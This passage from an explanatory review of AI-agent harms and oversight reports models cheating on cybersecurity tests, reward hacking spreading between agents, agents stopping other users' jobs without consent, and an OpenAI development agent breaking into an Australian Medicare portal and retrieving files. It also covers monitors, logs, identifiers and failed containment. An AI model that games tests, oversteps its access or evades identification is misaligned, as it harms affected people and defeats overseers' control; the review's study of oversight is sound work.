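| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all the models worked as agents on the same scenarios. A model needs some freedom to act before it can delete another team's file, but how often it abuses that freedom evidently depends on other things, probably including its training. The ranking may also depend on the tests. Five leading models all cheated in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. They included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had the seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's ranking. The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked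 afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that nobody prompted them to cheat, and that its figures are lower bounds because the detection software may have missed some cheating.

Reports from users give a rough idea of what happens outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them, destructive actions for 17.2% and reward hacking for 6.0%. About 79% caused either no damage or a recoverable loss, while 121 caused irreversible or critical harm. The collection cannot show how often agents misbehave, since few people post about an agent that did its job. It is also likely to miss delayed and diffuse harms, which no single user can see.

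None of this evidence isolates the effect of agency, because none of it compares the harm that results when the same model is given the same tasks as a chatbot advising a person and as an agent acting alone.

### What happens in groups

Interaction between agents is more likely than thresholds to produce new harms, because a group can fail in ways its members would not alone. Chat-based models normally influence each other only through people, while agents can work directly on the same files, budgets and calendars.

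Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers built on the same model. In one task the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because, with 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, even perfect software would have to treat 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

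Teams of agents usually made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

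The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole program or fix problems they found. After the researchers adjusted for testing, finding problems and trying to fix them, the single agent's average advantage across models fell from 24 points to about 4. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety and providing a written safety specification brought most teams close to the single agent's level. All five models were from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict between goals, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams cause harm.

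Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and in 34% after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

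A group of agents can do badly even when its members are no worse on average. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents could send a request to resource A, send it to resource B, or wait. A group could complete all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers showed each agent a number. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, they tended to respond alike, and none of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. When the researchers redistributed these numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one, nine of the 24 groups did. The total number of requests to A hardly changed, at 160 and 158 out of a possible 216. This supports the concern raised in 2024 about agents with shared components, although the loss here came from similar responses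 and involved no malfunction.

Agents that work for different people face another difficulty because their users may want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinating agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Agents in larger teams were often passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it,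 so a good result for the group could hide bad treatment of some users.

In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients the same day by moving routine appointments. Better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Group failures are therefore not an inevitable result of agency.

These harms are also not entirely new. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on human bystanders and organisations, and the flash crash happened long before language-model agents existed. The main novelty is that several copies of a model that behaves well alone can produce a worse result together. The coordinator in Paliskara and colleagues' study avoided many of these failures by deciding for everyone. Outside the laboratory, that would give more control to whoever runs the coordinator, which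 is the concentration of power that the 2023 authors feared.

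## What oversight do the researchers propose, and would it work?

To prevent or repair harm caused by an agent, people first have to know that an agent is involved. In 2024, Chan and colleagues examined three ways to improve what they call visibility into agents: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. All three depend mainly on the deployer that offers an agent to users, because it can already see the agent's inputs and outputs.

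### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs that shows that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in the header of a request to another company's software. The deployer adds the mark for others to see, such as the bank that handles a payment or the person who receives it. A general mark is enough to tell people they are dealing with a machine, but an investigator who wants to hold someone responsible needs a mark that identifies the particular agent. Making such a mark trustworthy may take cryptography. Watermarks are weak because hostile users may easily remove them.

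The identifier can lead to an agent card, a more detailed record. The card might list the underlying system's test results and past incidents, along with the goal, tools and permissions of the copy in use. It might also name the copy's user, developers and deployer.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the card's use with a financial scam. A third party reports to a regulator that an agent is defrauding people. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator matches it to the card and asks the deployer to investigate further or shut the agent down. If the card also names the user, the regulator knows whom to pursue.

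This procedure begins with someone noticing the fraud, so it can stop a scam in progress but probably won't prevent one. It also depends on the card being accurate, and a fraudster won't list fraud as the agent's goal. That may be why Chan and colleagues would have the card record what the system appears to be achieving as well as what the user specified. Even after a shutdown, the same user could start another agent with the same instructions and memory.

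With real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or the company whose service the agent is using can step in. It works best for clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or a ban on releasing sensitive data. A monitor can also compare agents, since prices that move together across many of them may be a sign of collusion. If an agent makes unusually large payments or starts many sub-agents, the deployer could pause it until the user approves, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. The deployer does not have to store anything, which matters to businesses with secrets to protect. However, a monitor can only catch behaviour that looks wrong at the time, so it may miss a biased hiring agent if none of the agent's individual decisions looks wrong.

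Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs that deployers and service providers keep for later use. A deployer's log is better for showing how a tool affected the agent, and a provider's log for showing what the agent did to the service. Investigators could combine logs to trace how a malfunction spread through a group of agents. Logs are also the best of the three measures for delayed harms, but only if companies keep them long enough, perhaps well beyond the life of the agent. Companies face commercial pressure not to do so. When Chan and colleagues wrote, several were offering business customers language models without logging. Google's version of this kept logs for 72 hours, but a rejected job applicant, for example, would be unlikely to find a lawyer in that time.

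### Agents that users run themselves

Some users download a model and run their own agent, so there is no deployer to add an identifier or keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest other sources of control, including companies that rent out computing power. These companies can notice very large deployments from the resources they use, and could ask the customer for proof of visibility measures. This would miss small deployments, and a single agent on a home computer may be enough to commit fraud.

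The services that agents need are the other source of control. A bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a trusted deployer. The agent might then use the bank's website as a person would, instead of the bank's interface for software. Chan and colleagues discuss better detection of disguised agents and proof of human identity for risky actions, but acknowledge that an agent could forge or steal identity documents. They also expect many users to prefer the official interfaces because these are more convenient. That is plausible for honest users, but dishonest users are the main worry here.

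### The costs of visibility

If agents do people's shopping and correspondence, records of the agents are almost records of the people, which would make deployers a convenient place for a government to spy on its citizens. Extending the measures to agents that people run themselves makes this worse, because a handful of companies dominate the rental of computing power, and watching their customers would amount to watching much of society. The measures could also concentrate power. If useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, people will feel pressure to use those deployers, even ones that log far too much or whose agents work badly in the user's language.

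Chan and colleagues would limit data collection according to the risk of the activity, and limit how much of the data each person can see. Most people with access might see only totals, while an investigator could obtain an identifiable user's records by showing a compelling need to an independent adjudicator. For agents that users run themselves, they favour exploring voluntary standards, supported by free software that lets users add identifiers without going through a deployer. They take inspiration from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Services could demand identifiers only for dangerous work, such as handling pathogens, and courts could count compliance in a user's favour when deciding liability.

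These mitigations would reduce the surveillance, but mostly by giving up visibility into the users who most need watching. Chan and colleagues concede that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use, and they call for more study of the measures rather than immediate adoption. They also warn that visibility is not enough, because the people an agent harms may know exactly what is happening and still have no power to stop it.

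Later work turned to the technology and law that visibility would need. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, describes shared technical systems outside the agents that would link actions to the people responsible and help detect and remedy harm. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a co-author of the visibility paper, applied the law of human agents to AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who draw on Kolt's work, consider several of that law's principles particularly relevant, including duties of disclosure and loyalty and rules on delegating work to sub-agents.

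### What companies disclose voluntarily

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of deployed agents, gives some idea of how much developers disclose voluntarily. It found plenty of information about capabilities but little about safety. The 2025 edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers fewer agents in more depth and found much the same. It has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 fields are empty because no public information exists. Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of these fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

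For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Seven agents had published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a local or home connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from. This is close to the identifier that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it establishes only that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. An investigator would still need OpenAI's help to find the user.

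Some companies have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, since websites can block agents they recognise. Browser Use, a product in the index, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, so it may ignore the files websites use to list pages that automated visitors may not read.

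The index may understate what companies do, because its researchers used public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments.

### The Medicare breach

The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, and one of those broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. As Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI gave it a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the published statistics it was supposed to use, it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency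 responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Time since previous event |
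|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 4 days |

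The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords. That may have been wrong, because the later statement that Gibson reports lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

Real-time monitoring could have removed most of the first 54 days. An agent that runs commands on another organisation's server breaks a clear rule, and Chan and colleagues thought monitoring would suit that kind of violation. The scale would make monitoring difficult, since OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms for people or software to sort through.

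Logs allowed OpenAI to discover the agent's actions, but only weeks later. The company must have kept some record for its review to find them, but it began that review only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. An identifier would probably have helped least. Services Australia could have used it to find out which company to call, but the agency first had to notice the intrusion, and it began investigating only after OpenAI's email.

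None of the three measures would have done much about the next 29 days, when OpenAI already knew about the breach. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon said that, in hindsight, telling government officials directly would have been more appropriate. A legal duty to report to a named authority within a fixed time would have addressed this delay better than more information about the agent. Chan and colleagues mention informing the authorities only as something a deployer might do after flagging a problem.

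The breach also exposes a gap in the scope of the 2024 paper. Chan and colleagues include agents that a company uses only internally, but they concentrate on deployment, partly because the scale of an agent's effects may not be apparent during development. This agent was still in development when it acted on a government server. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach a new kind of cyber incident and offers to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour. Kwon said that OpenAI had since changed its procedures to make incident reporting immediate.

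### Do people watch their agents?

Much of the everyday oversight of agents falls to their users. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The developers were unusually well placed to supervise an agent, since most had at least seven years' programming experience and 12 used agents every day.

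The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and above all into reviewing the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they had divided the work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. Some had also found that stepping in halfway was not worth the trouble. One said that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it and restart with a new prompt.

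The developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed summaries instead of reading everything, and they tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". These shortcuts save time, but relying on tests fails when an agent reward hacks, because it can pass them without writing correct code.

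The study is small, and 12 of its 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. It also describes agents from the summer of 2025 doing short tasks. People have more reason to monitor an agent on longer tasks, but they also have far more to read.

### Rules that depend on how agentic a system is

Some of the same researchers also propose restrictions, since better information alone does not limit what an agent may do. The 2023 paper suggests keeping systems above some level of agency out of critical sectors. Such a threshold is difficult to apply because one product can fall on both sides of it. On the five-level scale of autonomy that Staufer and colleagues use, an ordinary chat is at level 1, while the "deep research" mode of the same product can be anywhere from level 3 to level 5. A regulator would have to set the limit for each mode of a product, then check which modes a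 hospital or power company had switched on.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to fit the rules to a system's whole agentic profile. Autonomy would determine how intensive the monitoring is, and efficacy how strict the safety requirements are. Goal complexity would guide how regulators verify the system's behaviour, and generality would determine how broad the regulation has to be. They argue that without such distinctions, regulators will apply the same standards to very different agents, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. A self-driving car, with high autonomy and efficacy but low generality, would need close monitoring and strict safety rules from a transport regulator. A general assistant that gives both legal and financial help might answer to several regulators at once.

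The interviews with developers give some support to the use of efficacy, but they raise a doubt about the rule for autonomy. Developers matched their scrutiny to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But few of them monitored agents more closely in real time when the agents had more autonomy. A regulator who asks for intensive monitoring of highly autonomous agents will probably have to rely on automated monitors or dedicated human ones.

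Mitchell and colleagues go further and oppose all fully autonomous agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would make an exception for systems that are contained, limited in capability and aligned with human values. The two groups disagree only about a small range of systems, such as an agent that runs without supervision inside a simulation. Who is right depends on whether anyone can be sure that the containment will hold. Containment failed for the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which favours the stricter position, at least for capable models.

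A ban on full autonomy might still not have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI had chosen its task and before the breach it would have looked like a research assistant. Mitchell and colleagues also object specifically to agents that run their own code outside set limits, and that objection fits this case better. OpenAI responded mainly with containment measures. According to Gibson, it restricted its research models' access to networks, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access.
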